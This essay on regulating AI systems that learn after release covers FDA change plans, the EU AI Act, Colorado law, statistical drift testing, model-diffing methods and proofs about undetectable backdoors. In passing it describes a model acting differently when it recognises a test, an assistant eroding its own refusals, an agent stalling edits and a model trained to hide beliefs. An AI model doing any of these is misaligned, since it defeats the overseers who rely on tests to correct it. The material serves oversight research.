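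A similar rule applies between manufacturers. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan, unless the FDA has since cleared a changed version in a later application.

An average can still hide harm to some patients. Suppose the detection rate rises from 90% to 93% for nine in ten patients and falls from 90% to 75% for the rest. The average rises to 91.2%, although one patient in ten is much less safe. González and colleagues want manufacturers to decide before approval what they will do when a new version is better for some groups and worse for others. They note that both American and European rules require monitoring without defining what counts as better or worse performance.

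The FDA also describes a case in which the monitor's retrained model can predict instability before it begins, while its false alarm rate and the share of emergencies it catches stay the same. The manufacturer would like to advertise this ability, but the plan doesn't mention prediction or include a method for testing it, so the manufacturer must apply again.

The same applies to other unplanned improvements. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that helps with shoulder scans and finds that it works better for some children. The software was already approved for children, but the plan did not list this improvement, so the manufacturer must submit a new application to add it to the label. In a third example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings makes a planned change but has to use a different method to decide which answers are correct, so it must also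 apply again. The FDA doesn't have to decide whether an unplanned change is good or bad, because the plan permits only what it lists.

### Automatic and local updates

A change plan must state whether each update will be made automatically by software or manually, which means with some human action, review or decision. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, which it also calls continuous learning, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on these updates.

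The plan must also state whether an update will be global (the same for every device on the market) or local (different for a particular hospital or patient). For local updates, the plan must explain which local conditions justify the difference. For example, the ventilator software could learn from one hospital's patients and then give different recommendations there than elsewhere.

Local updates are harder to test because each version has less data behind it. Suppose a retrained monitor catches 90% of the emergencies in its test, and the manufacturer wants to show with the usual 95% confidence interval that the true rate is above 88%. If the test includes n emergencies, the manufacturer needs

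1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n) ≤ 0.02

which gives n ≥ 865. A hospital with 50 such emergencies a month would need more than 17 months to test one local update. A hundred hospitals of that size could together test a global update in less than a week.

Frequent automatic updates create a different statistical problem. A version whose true detection rate is only 88% has about a 2.5% chance of passing this test by luck. If software produced such a version every day and tested each one on fresh data, the chance of at least one passing within 28 days would be 1 − 0.975²⁸, or about 51%. An automatic system therefore needs a stricter test or a limit on the number of attempts, even if each individual test is sound.

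A device that learns in use also needs people to supply the right answers. In radiology, González and colleagues expect doctors to record their findings in a fixed format, since free-text reports vary too much in style to be reliable training data. They also point out that privacy rules may force a manufacturer to delete old scans, which would make it harder to keep the model from forgetting what it learned from them.

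There seems to be no published count of authorised plans that let a device learn in use. In the FDA's examples of the patient monitor, the ventilator software and the shoulder scanner, the manufacturer retrains the model and tests the result before release. González and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported any update with new data. That figure predates the final guidance and covers all retraining, so it can't show how widely change plans are now used. It does show that the FDA had little experience of devices that change often when it wrote the rules for them.

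### Planned learning under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in medical devices. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. If someone later makes a "substantial modification", the law treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment.

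Article 3(23) of the Act defines this kind of change. Let F mean that the provider foresaw or planned the change in the original assessment, C that the change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, and P that it alters the intended purpose. The change is a substantial modification if

(not F) and (C or P)

On this definition, a change that the provider planned is not a substantial modification, however large. Article 43(4), in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, confirms this for systems that "continue to learn" after release, if the provider determined the changes at the original assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The Act's preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 128*, describes this learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and adds that the original assessment must have covered the changes.

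The most detailed discussion of how this would work is *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or advice, which is relevant because the paper argues against a broad reading of "substantial modification". In CERRE's interpretation, Article 43(4) could cover systems that learn from users' interactions or feedback, as long as the changes stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

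In the United States, FDA staff review every change plan before it takes effect. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider itself carries out the conformity assessment for most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring. The provider of a hiring tool can therefore set the limits on the tool's learning, judge whether they are adequate and later decide whether a change stayed within them. Authorities can check afterwards, but no regulator has to approve the limits in advance.

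That gives providers a reason to plan broadly. CERRE calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice, because it determines who has to reassess the system later. The FDA discourages very broad plans by asking that each plan list a few specific changes. The AI Act requires a detailed description of the planned changes but doesn't limit their number.

### A hiring tool and a hospital

CERRE tests the European definition of a substantial modification on an imaginary retailer, which buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department later uses the tool to choose existing employees for promotion. The department also adds attendance records and performance reviews, which the vendor never used to train or test the model, and a feature that evaluates candidates from video recordings. If the original assessment didn't cover these changes, they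 are probably a substantial modification, because the tool has a new purpose, new data and new functions.

The answer is less clear when the retailer changes only one thing. It might use the tool for every job it advertises, including manager and accountant roles. The tool would still rank external applicants, but the vendor assessed it only for entry-level roles. Or the department might retrain the model regularly on the latest 12 months of applications. The data would be the same kind as before, but the tool's accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups.

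The department could also use a setting provided by the vendor to lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. This changes neither the code nor the training data, but it can change who gets an interview. Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and group B's average is half a standard deviation below group A's. With the cut-off one standard deviation above group A's average, 16% of group A and 7% of group B pass. If the department lowers the cut-off to group A's average, 50% of A and 31% of B pass. Group B's pass rate rises from 42% to 62% of group A's, but the gap between the two rates grows from 9 to 19 percentage points. The tool therefore looks fairer if the vendor's assessment used the ratio of the pass rates, but less fair if it used the gap.

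In CERRE's last variant, the vendor replaces the tool's general-purpose model with a newer one, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. The vendor might avoid a new assessment if it had planned for such replacements. For example, its documentation could allow a new model only if the tool ranks a fixed set of past applications at least as accurately as before, with no larger differences between groups. Without such a plan, the vendor might have to keep the old model or repeat the assessment whenever it adopted a new one.

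CERRE's hospital example shows that harm can occur even if everyone follows their plans. The hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and system C uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. System D helps allocate beds and plan discharges, based partly on C's estimates.

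Suppose the vendor of system A retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients, as its change plan allows, and its estimates for elderly people become more accurate. System C raises an alarm when the estimated chance of deterioration passes 40% for a high-risk patient or 60% for a low-risk one. After the update, system A moves a 78-year-old man from high risk to low. On his second night on the ward, his estimated chance of deterioration reaches 50%. System C would have raised an alarm before the update, but now it does not, even though system A has improved and nobody has modified system C.

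Neither vendor has made a substantial modification, but the combined system now carries a different risk. The FDA suggests that device makers consider whether they need to test an update together with other equipment that uses the device's results. That would help here if system A's vendor knew which products the hospital had connected to it and could test them all. The hospital is more likely to know, but it didn't make the change and may not hear about it in time.

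Small updates to a single system can also add up to a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that regulators could require periodic checks for this, though it acknowledges that they would mean extra work for providers. The checks would serve much the same purpose as the FDA's comparison with the original device, but if they were annual, gradual decline could go unnoticed for a year.

### When the European rules start

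These rules don't yet apply to high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, partly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

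A system on the market before the relevant date will generally come under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider might release a hiring tool in November 2027, let it learn for years, and argue that this changed only its behaviour, not its design. The amended Act apparently doesn't settle whether learned changes to a model's weights count as changes to its design.

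Providers are also waiting for guidance on what counts as a substantial modification. In June 2026, CERRE still described it as forthcoming. The European Commission had published draft guidelines in May, but they covered which systems are high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that the draft came more than three months late and that guidance on providers' duties would follow. According to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, the Commission later extended the consultation on the draft to July 23.

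CERRE wants those guidelines to include lists of changes that do and don't qualify, as European guidance on medical software already does. CERRE also recommends the method in the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. Under that method, a company asks whether a software update creates or increases a risk that its original assessment didn't anticipate, such as a new way to attack the product. That question is easier to answer for an update that somebody wrote than for one that a model learned, because a programmer can usually explain what the new code is for.

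### Colorado and aviation

Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems, Senate Bill 24-205, made an exception for planned learning. A change to a high-risk system was not an "intentional and substantial modification" if it resulted from the system's continued learning, the company using the system had determined it in advance in an impact assessment, and the technical documentation included it. The wording closely resembled the European exemption, but Colorado had the company using the system plan the changes, whereas the AI Act gives that task to the provider. A hiring tool can learn different things from different employers' applicants, so an employer may be better able than the provider to anticipate the changes, but it is less likely to have anyone who understands the model.

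No one tested the exemption, because Colorado repealed the law before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* describes the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Under it, someone "intentionally and substantially modifies" a system by making a deliberate change that materially alters the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use.

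This test depends only on how a system is used. If a hiring tool gradually learns to rank older applicants lower, its use has not changed, and arguably nobody made a deliberate change either. The new law also dropped the old one's requirement for impact assessments, so there would be no document in which to plan the learning. Developers must still tell the companies using their systems about material updates that may affect performance. An applicant can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws, and a rejected applicant can ask for a human review. Colorado has therefore moved from planning for a system's changes to dealing with their effects on individuals.

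In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more cautious. The 2024 edition of its concept paper on machine learning covered only models that finish learning before approval. Manufacturers could retrain a model on the ground and seek approval for the new version, but the paper gave them no way to get approval for a model that learns in service. The AI Act's exemption for planned learning doesn't solve this because, as Mayer Brown explains, the Act leaves AI in civil aviation largely to aviation legislation.

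### Would this work for general-purpose models?

A change plan depends on a clear statement of what the product is for. The patient monitor has one job, and its maker can count how often it succeeds. A general-purpose model can write a poem, summarise a contract and look for flaws in a program. CERRE notes that systems built on such models usually have no original conformity assessment, so a changed version has nothing to be compared with. The one-third compute rule covers changes to the models themselves, but it measures only the amount of training.

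The purpose of a general-purpose system can also change without anyone modifying the software. In another of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its employees an AI assistant. Staff in the personnel department still rank applicants themselves, but some have the assistant summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. It is unclear at what point the company has turned the assistant into a high-risk hiring tool. An agent could make this even less clear by starting to compare applicants as a step in a larger task, without anyone choosing to use it for hiring.

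The Commission's draft guidelines would give some of these systems an intended purpose by default. datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples promote them. This would close a loophole, but it would also make a change plan very hard to write, because one model update could change a hiring tool, an exam marker and a credit scorer at once, and the provider would need acceptance criteria for each.

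It is also hard to list what a general-purpose model might learn. OpenAI's standard tests missed the flattery in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, so a change plan based on those tests would have allowed the update. Training on bad car-maintenance advice made GPT-4o misbehave on unrelated subjects, so a plan for a car-maintenance assistant would need tests on subjects that have nothing to do with cars.

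Medical regulation also relies on a device's label, which would not work for a chatbot. When the patient monitor learned to predict emergencies, the manufacturer needed a new application because it wanted to advertise the ability. Hospitals generally buy and use monitors for the purposes on the label. But if a chatbot became better at planning cyberattacks, its users could discover this even if its provider didn't advertise it.

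Even testing an update could cause legal problems. AI companies often send some users' requests to a new version and compare the results, as Cursor did with Composer. CERRE asks whether such a trial counts as research, which the AI Act exempts before release, or as use of a modified system. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and every update to a system that learns in use is in some sense such a test. Providers of high-risk systems can run real-world tests if they register them, file a plan and obtain the participants' consent, but there seems to be no equivalent procedure for general-purpose models.

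Change plans could work better for narrow products built on general-purpose models, such as Cursor's Tab. Its maker could state that it will retrain the model several times a day on accepted and rejected suggestions. It could commit to running a fixed set of security tests on each version, comparing the results with those of the original model, and restoring an earlier version after a failure. Composer, which can carry out whole programming tasks, would be harder to cover. It developed a habit of asking questions to put off risky edits, and a plan would have caught this only if it limited how far the editing rate could fall.

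A provider of a general-purpose model could instead list what must not change. Its plan might allow any update that keeps the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests and its score on a test of hazardous knowledge below set limits. That would suit a model with many legitimate uses, because the provider wouldn't have to predict every improvement. It would also reverse the FDA's approach, which requires a new application for an unplanned ability even if it is useful. But the provider could then release a model with a dangerous new ability if none of the tests in the plan measured it.

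## Can tests or inspection show that a model has learned something forbidden?

A provider who promises that certain things about a model won't change needs a way to check. A tester can question the model and judge its answers. An inspector with access to the weights can also compare the model's internal activity before and after it learned. Researchers have detected changes in both ways, mostly in small models they had changed on purpose. A model that keeps learning while people use it is harder to check.

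### Why a test result expires

Government institutes today test a fixed copy of a model, and the public later uses the same copy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to describe what happens when the copy isn't fixed. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, knows little about exploiting known flaws and writes secure code by default. It then learns for six months from users accepting, rejecting or correcting its suggestions.

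Some of those users are security researchers with legitimate questions, and CodeBot gets better at exploiting flaws. Others push back when it refuses a request, often with good reason. Because the updates reward whatever satisfied the user, CodeBot gradually refuses less. It might also learn to be more careful when questions look like a formal test. The original test report no longer describes the model in use, even though nobody attacked it.

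The essay suggests four responses:

- Drift limits would require a model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that testers examined, and would trigger new tests if it moved further.
- Update logs would record what the model learned from use, so that investigators could trace a problem afterwards.
- Separated components would keep the part of the model that holds its safeguards apart from the part that learns.
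- Continuous certification would replace a single approval with ongoing monitoring by the regulator.

The essay acknowledges that none of these is fully developed. Separated components face a problem that Jin and colleagues met: when they tried to confine dangerous knowledge to removable experts, much of it stayed in the rest of the model. Under continuous certification, a model that learns from the test conversations may learn to pass the tests without becoming any safer. A provider can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off, but it may still have to run a great many tests.

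### How many tests it would take

Suppose a rule allows a model to give harmful help in at most 1 in 1,000 attempts. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate above 0.001 with 95% confidence, the tester needs

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n ≥ 2,995, or about 3,000 clean trials. That is manageable for one fixed model. If a service has 10,000 copies that learn separately, and the tester checks each of them daily, the total is 30 million trials a day, and someone or something has to judge every answer.

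Requiring a perfect score also fails many good copies. A copy that fails once in 10,000 attempts has a tenth of the failure rate the rule allows, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. If all 10,000 copies were that good, about 2,600 would fail the test each day. Allowing one failure would require about 4,700 trials per copy, but only about 8% of these good copies would fail.

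Sampling reduces the number of trials. If the tester ran 3,000 trials on each of 315 randomly chosen copies, and none failed, it could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all copies exceed the limit. This takes about 945,000 trials, 3% of the number needed to test every copy. But almost 100 of the 10,000 copies could still exceed the limit, and the sample would probably miss any particular one. Spreading 3,000 trials across all the copies would take even fewer trials, but it would only measure the average failure rate. Nine copies that failed every time would raise that average to only 0.9 in 1,000 if the others never failed.

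Shared updates help far more, because one test covers every user who gets the same weights. A company that released a new version every five hours, as Cursor has sometimes done with Composer, would need about 14,400 trials a day however many customers it had. But that test covers only what the weights have learned. Stored notes can also weaken refusals, as they did in Shao and colleagues' coding agent, so a tester would also have to run the shared model with a sample of users' notes.

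Another way to save money is to use a cheap test to decide where to run the expensive ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a hosted model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to the likeliest next tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers average several replies and test whether the averages have changed by more than chance would explain. The method can detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though changes made with adapters are harder to catch. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one service every hour costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeating a short algebra test. But many providers don't release the probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, 23% of the services the researchers could reach released them.

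This check shows that a model has changed, but not what it has learned. A customer could use it to find out that a supposedly fixed model is no longer the one that testers approved. For a model that learns every day, the alarm would go off every day, so the check would mostly help a tester skip copies that had probably not changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats large-scale monitoring as a trade-off between accuracy and cost. With 10,000 copies checked hourly, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 2,400 false alarms a day.

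### Measuring drift

A drift limit needs a unit of measurement and a known margin of error, and most studies of changed models report neither. Jerry Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tries to supply both. (Kaplan teaches at Stanford and is not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan.)

The instrument has three sets of prompts. One has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access or resources than its task needs. Another has 30 questions about whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these questions comes in six wordings. The third set has 35 harmful requests from a standard test. A separate AI model classifies each reply as desired or not, and drift is the change in the percentage of desired replies.

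Kaplan asked every model every question twice. Since both sets of answers came from the same model, any difference between them was noise. On self-interest, the difference was typically about three percentage points. The statistical test wrongly reported a change for two of the 40 model versions, as expected by chance.

Kaplan fine-tuned two open-weight models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers to create drift of known strength. Kaplan compared each model with a copy trained on correct answers to the same questions, because fine-tuning has side effects of its own. Training on correct medical advice alone reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama refused by 19 percentage points. The table shows the change in self-interest in percentage points, where a negative number means fewer desired replies. Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers,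 so Kaplan tested it with this feature on and off.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the instrument detected no drift until harmful answers made up 90% of the training data. With reasoning off, it detected clear drift in the same weights at 50%. Kaplan doesn't know why reasoning has this effect. In the version trained on 75% harmful answers, even 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four-fifths of the drift. Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a model could pass its test with full reasoning and then serve customers with less or none. Kaplan recommends testing models both with and without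 reasoning.

The instrument worked less well with the other batteries. With reasoning on, the version trained entirely on harmful advice accepted being stopped or modified 85.8% of the time, down from 88.5%, and Kaplan treats this difference as only suggestive. Acceptance fell clearly, by 10 to 20 points, only when reasoning was off and at least 75% of the training answers were harmful. The battery of harmful requests is so short that it can reliably detect only changes of about 11 to 23 points.

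Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of catching a real change. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. In one comparison on Llama, 30 questions could detect a change of 10.8 points. To detect 5 points, the tester would need

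30 × (10.8 / 5)² ≈ 140 questions

The model that classified the replies caused only 2% to 16% of the variation, so a better one would help little. Most of the variation came from the tested models, which answer differently each time.

A legal drift limit therefore has to be wider than the smallest change the test can detect. If a law allowed five points of drift and the official test had 30 questions, a provider could exceed the limit without anyone being able to show it. Changes in rare failures are even harder to detect, because telling a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Replies to different wordings of one question are not independent. In Kaplan's data, they multiplied the variance by up to three, which would raise the number of replies needed to up to about 12,000.

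The limit would also have to apply to particular tendencies. In a preliminary run, Kaplan combined seven tendencies into one score, which fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while self-interest alone fell by about 18. A limit on change of any kind would also count improvements against the provider, such as a model learning Portuguese or becoming more honest.

The study covers two models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and its questions look like test questions. A model that behaved differently when it recognised a test could make any measurement of this kind unreliable. Kaplan found no sign that this had affected the results, but could not rule it out.

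### Predicting where learning will lead

A provider could try to predict drift instead of measuring it afterward. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that testing a general-purpose system after every update would be ideal but is infeasible if the system changes often and learns separately for each user. They want testers to study a system's "trajectory", the path it takes as it learns.

The proposed testing would begin in a sandbox, a closed environment where many copies of a system go through long periods of simulated use. The testers could script the conversations, have simulated users react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its next task. At regular intervals they would switch learning off and run ordinary tests, producing a series of scores for each copy. With enough copies, they could estimate how often ordinary use leads to unsafe behaviour, and how much effort an attacker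 would need to make a safe copy behave unsafely.

The sandbox would also supply data for a monitor. Each stretch of simulated use provides one example, consisting of the system's starting state, the interactions that followed, and its final test scores. A monitor trained on thousands of these examples could forecast a live system's scores. It might warn CodeBot's provider that one customer's copy had a 15% chance of falling below the required refusal rate within a month, giving the provider time to pause that copy's learning.

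This is a proposal, and Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments. They also set out two reasons why it might fail. One is chaos, the problem that limits weather forecasts. In a chaotic system, a small error d₀ in measuring the starting state grows exponentially:

d(t) = d₀e^(λt)

Suppose the error doubles every day, so that λ is about 0.69, and the monitor's forecast is useless once the error passes 0.1. If the monitor measures the starting state to within 0.001, the forecast stays useful for about 6.6 days, the time the error takes to grow a hundredfold (log₂100). Measuring ten times more precisely adds only 3.3 days.

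The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, states that it settles into and seldom leaves. A customer-service agent might become strict or generous, depending on its early customers. If every simulated customer were reasonable, all the copies might become strict, and the testers would never see the generous version. A sandbox run can also end too early. A 50-round run would have missed the sudden change in Shao and colleagues' refund agent.

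By the same arithmetic as before, if 300 simulated runs all end well, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs end badly. Among 10,000 live copies, almost 100 could still end badly, and even that estimate assumes that the simulated users resemble the real ones. Two diverging runs are enough to show that a system is chaotic, but testers can't rule out chaos however many runs behave well.

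Pacchiardi and colleagues would rather have developers choose learning methods that avoid these problems. One is a "contractive" update rule, under which two copies that receive the same inputs become more alike with each update. If every update halves the difference between them, ten updates reduce it to less than a thousandth of its original size. A drawback, presumably, is that the system's early lessons fade in the same way. A developer could also stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable, or add a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when the monitor's forecasts become uncertain. A regulator could check fairly easily whether a system has such a circuit-breaker, but would find it much harder to check whether the monitor triggers it at the right time.

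### Comparing a model before and after it learned

Behavioural tests sample a tiny fraction of the requests a model might receive, and a model that keeps learning can change after it passes them. An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms that keep the model safe still work. For example, if researchers knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, a program could check them after every batch of updates, perhaps detecting a change before it showed in the model's answers. The essay acknowledges that the necessary tools don't exist yet, because current methods describe a model that isn't changing.

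Besides questioning the models, Kaplan measured how far their activations had moved along directions associated with particular traits, a technique similar to persona vectors. In the Qwen version trained on 75% harmful answers, the reading for power-seeking had made 71% of its full shift, although the model's answers looked normal with reasoning on. But training on correct advice had already moved the same reading about twice as far as the harmful content moved it afterward, so an inspector who saw only the reading would have flagged a harmless model.

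Other methods look for changes without choosing the traits in advance. MNEME, which Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reviving Your MNEME*, needs the original model and the changed one but not the training data. It runs about 200 million tokens of general text through both and trains a "crosscoder", a program that breaks their activations into roughly 100,000 shared patterns, of which only a few are active at once. Each pattern has a certain strength in each model, and the two can be compared with the ratio

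R = strength before / (strength before + strength after)

An R of 0.5 means that training did not change the pattern's strength. If the strength rose from 1 to 3, R is 0.25. Another AI model then reads the texts that activate each changed pattern and describes what they have in common.

MNEME's accuracy varied with the kind of training. After the researchers made three models unlearn hazardous knowledge, it was 92% to 98% accurate at predicting which academic subjects the models had become worse at. For a model trained on insecure code, it matched strengthened patterns to the model's harmful answers with 68.2% accuracy according to the paper's results table, but 50% according to its introduction. After benign fine-tuning on Alpaca, it scored 92.9%, no better than the 94.1% GPT-4o scored by guessing the side effects from a description of the task.

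*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that standard crosscoders consistently miss the important changes after narrow fine-tuning, which means training on a single subject or behaviour. A crosscoder is trained to reproduce both models' activations as accurately as possible on average. A rare, faint pattern hardly affects that average, so the crosscoder misses it, even if the pattern causes the new behaviour. The paper's version is also trained to reproduce the difference between the two models. On ten narrowly trained models, it found patterns that changed the trained behaviour when the researchers strengthened or weakened them.

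A simpler method did about as well. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first few tokens. Averaging mostly cancels differences that depend on a particular text and leaves any shift that occurs in every text. They translated this shift into words and added it to the model's activations to exaggerate its effect. A model trained on false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary", even though the web texts were not about cakes.

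An AI agent used these clues to try to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. With five questions to the models, it identified the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent without the clues managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the clues got most of the details right for only 30% of the models.

These results don't carry over well to broad or mixed training. Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model for general conversation left little or no trace, and that training it on a somewhat wider field left a partial trace. When they mixed the training examples with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent could no longer identify the subject reliably. They think the trace comes from overfitting. If every example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by always favouring baking slightly. A system that learns from its users gets mixed data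 by default, so this method would be less reliable for a regulator of such systems.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, made some progress on mixed data. Their method compares the scores that the two models give to each possible next token:

Δ = score after training − score before training

The method records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of about 30,000 points in ordinary text, then finds which tokens appear most often. It needs only the models' output scores, so an inspector could use it on a hosted model if the provider released all of them. It still identified the subject of the training with twice as much unrelated text as relevant text.

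The researchers also tried it on a model that others had trained to hold 52 odd beliefs and then to hide them. In one pass, the method found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, related to a belief that AI training rewards recipes containing chocolate, however unsuitable. Other beliefs appeared only when the researchers used different text, such as Spanish. But the researchers already had the list of beliefs. An inspector without it who found only the word "chocolate" would still have to work out what was wrong. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as an early step in an audit and say it needs testing in more varied settings. In a live service, a dangerous subject might account for only one token in a thousand, compared with one in three in their hardest mixture.

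All these comparisons need a copy of the model from before the change, so a law that relied on them would have to require providers to keep the version that testers approved. The comparison would be harder if a provider replaced the model with one of a different design. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) offers a method for such cases, but presents it as a first step that other tests must confirm.

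### Behaviour that someone has hidden

A model's trainer may also deliberately build in a hidden mechanism, called a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically that no practical test or inspection can always find one. It gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

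If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, the result applies to any model that sorts inputs into categories. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone can check it, and much of internet security already depends on this. Under that assumption, no efficient tester (one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows) can find even one application on which the altered model and an honest one would differ without the key, so even billions of clean trials would give the bank no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor.

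Giving the bank the weights and the training data doesn't always help. For two simple learning methods, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a company could run the agreed training program on the agreed data, tamper only with the random numbers the program uses, and plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection could detect. The proofs assume that certain problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. The proof for one method relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the proof for the other relies on the problem of finding a faint structure hidden in random data.

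The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that every hidden behaviour is undetectable. The stronger version, in which the inspector has the weights, covers simple models but not today's language models. The theorem also concerns deliberate sabotage by whoever trains the model. If a model became less careful because its users liked agreeable answers, no secret key hides the change, so the methods in the earlier sections may still find it.

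Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, narrows the threat further. If hidden behaviour enters a model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark the inputs that should trigger it, the training procedure must be able to learn the trigger from those examples. An inspector with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the trigger too. The argument also covers some training on people's preferences between answers, which matters for systems that learn from users' ratings. But the inspector first needs examples of the trigger, and the proof gives no way to find them.

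An outsider who can only supply examples and ratings is therefore in a weaker position than the provider or one of its employees, who can also control the weights and the random numbers. To guard against a provider or employee, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process instead of the finished model. The trainer would prove that it had run the agreed program correctly, using random numbers that the checker had supplied or could verify. Producing this proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and both sides must agree on the program in advance.

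A customer can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to each input before the model processes it. The customer needs to know roughly how large the secret adjustments to an input could be, and too much noise makes the model useless. Training the model a little further is also unreliable, because backdoors based on signatures can survive it.

These results give regulators another reason to require update logs. If a log contained the data, program and random numbers used for each update, an auditor could repeat a few updates and check that they produced the same weights. But this would give the auditor access to users' private conversations. An exact match might also be hard to get, since Chauvin and colleagues found that even an unchanged model gives slightly different numbers from one request to the next.

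## Who would a learning rule bind, and could it be enforced?

An update log helps an auditor only if the law requires someone to keep it. If a model doesn't change after release, its developer is the natural choice. If a model learns in use, several parties may have shaped it, and the most recent one to change it may understand it less than the others do.

### The insurance example

In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its general-purpose model. A software company retrains the model and sells it as a tool to insurance agents. One agent's daily use then changes the tool until it illegally discriminates against clients, though nobody intended this.

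The bias could return through ordinary use. Suppose the tool recommends which applicants to accept, and after a run of burglary claims the agent often overrules it and rejects people from certain streets. The tool then learns to recommend rejecting them itself. If most residents of those streets are Black, it may also learn other signs that an applicant is Black, such as surnames or schools, and recommend rejecting Black applicants from elsewhere.

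The agent's corrections caused the change, and an agent who can never be liable has little reason to be careful about what the tool learns. But the agent may be unable to notice the problem. Suppose the tool comes to reject 10% of white applicants and 20% of equally qualified Black applicants, and the agent handles 180 white and 20 Black applicants a year. The standard error of the difference is

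√(0.1 × 0.9 / 180 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 20) ≈ 0.09

After a whole year, the gap of 0.10 is hardly larger than the noise.

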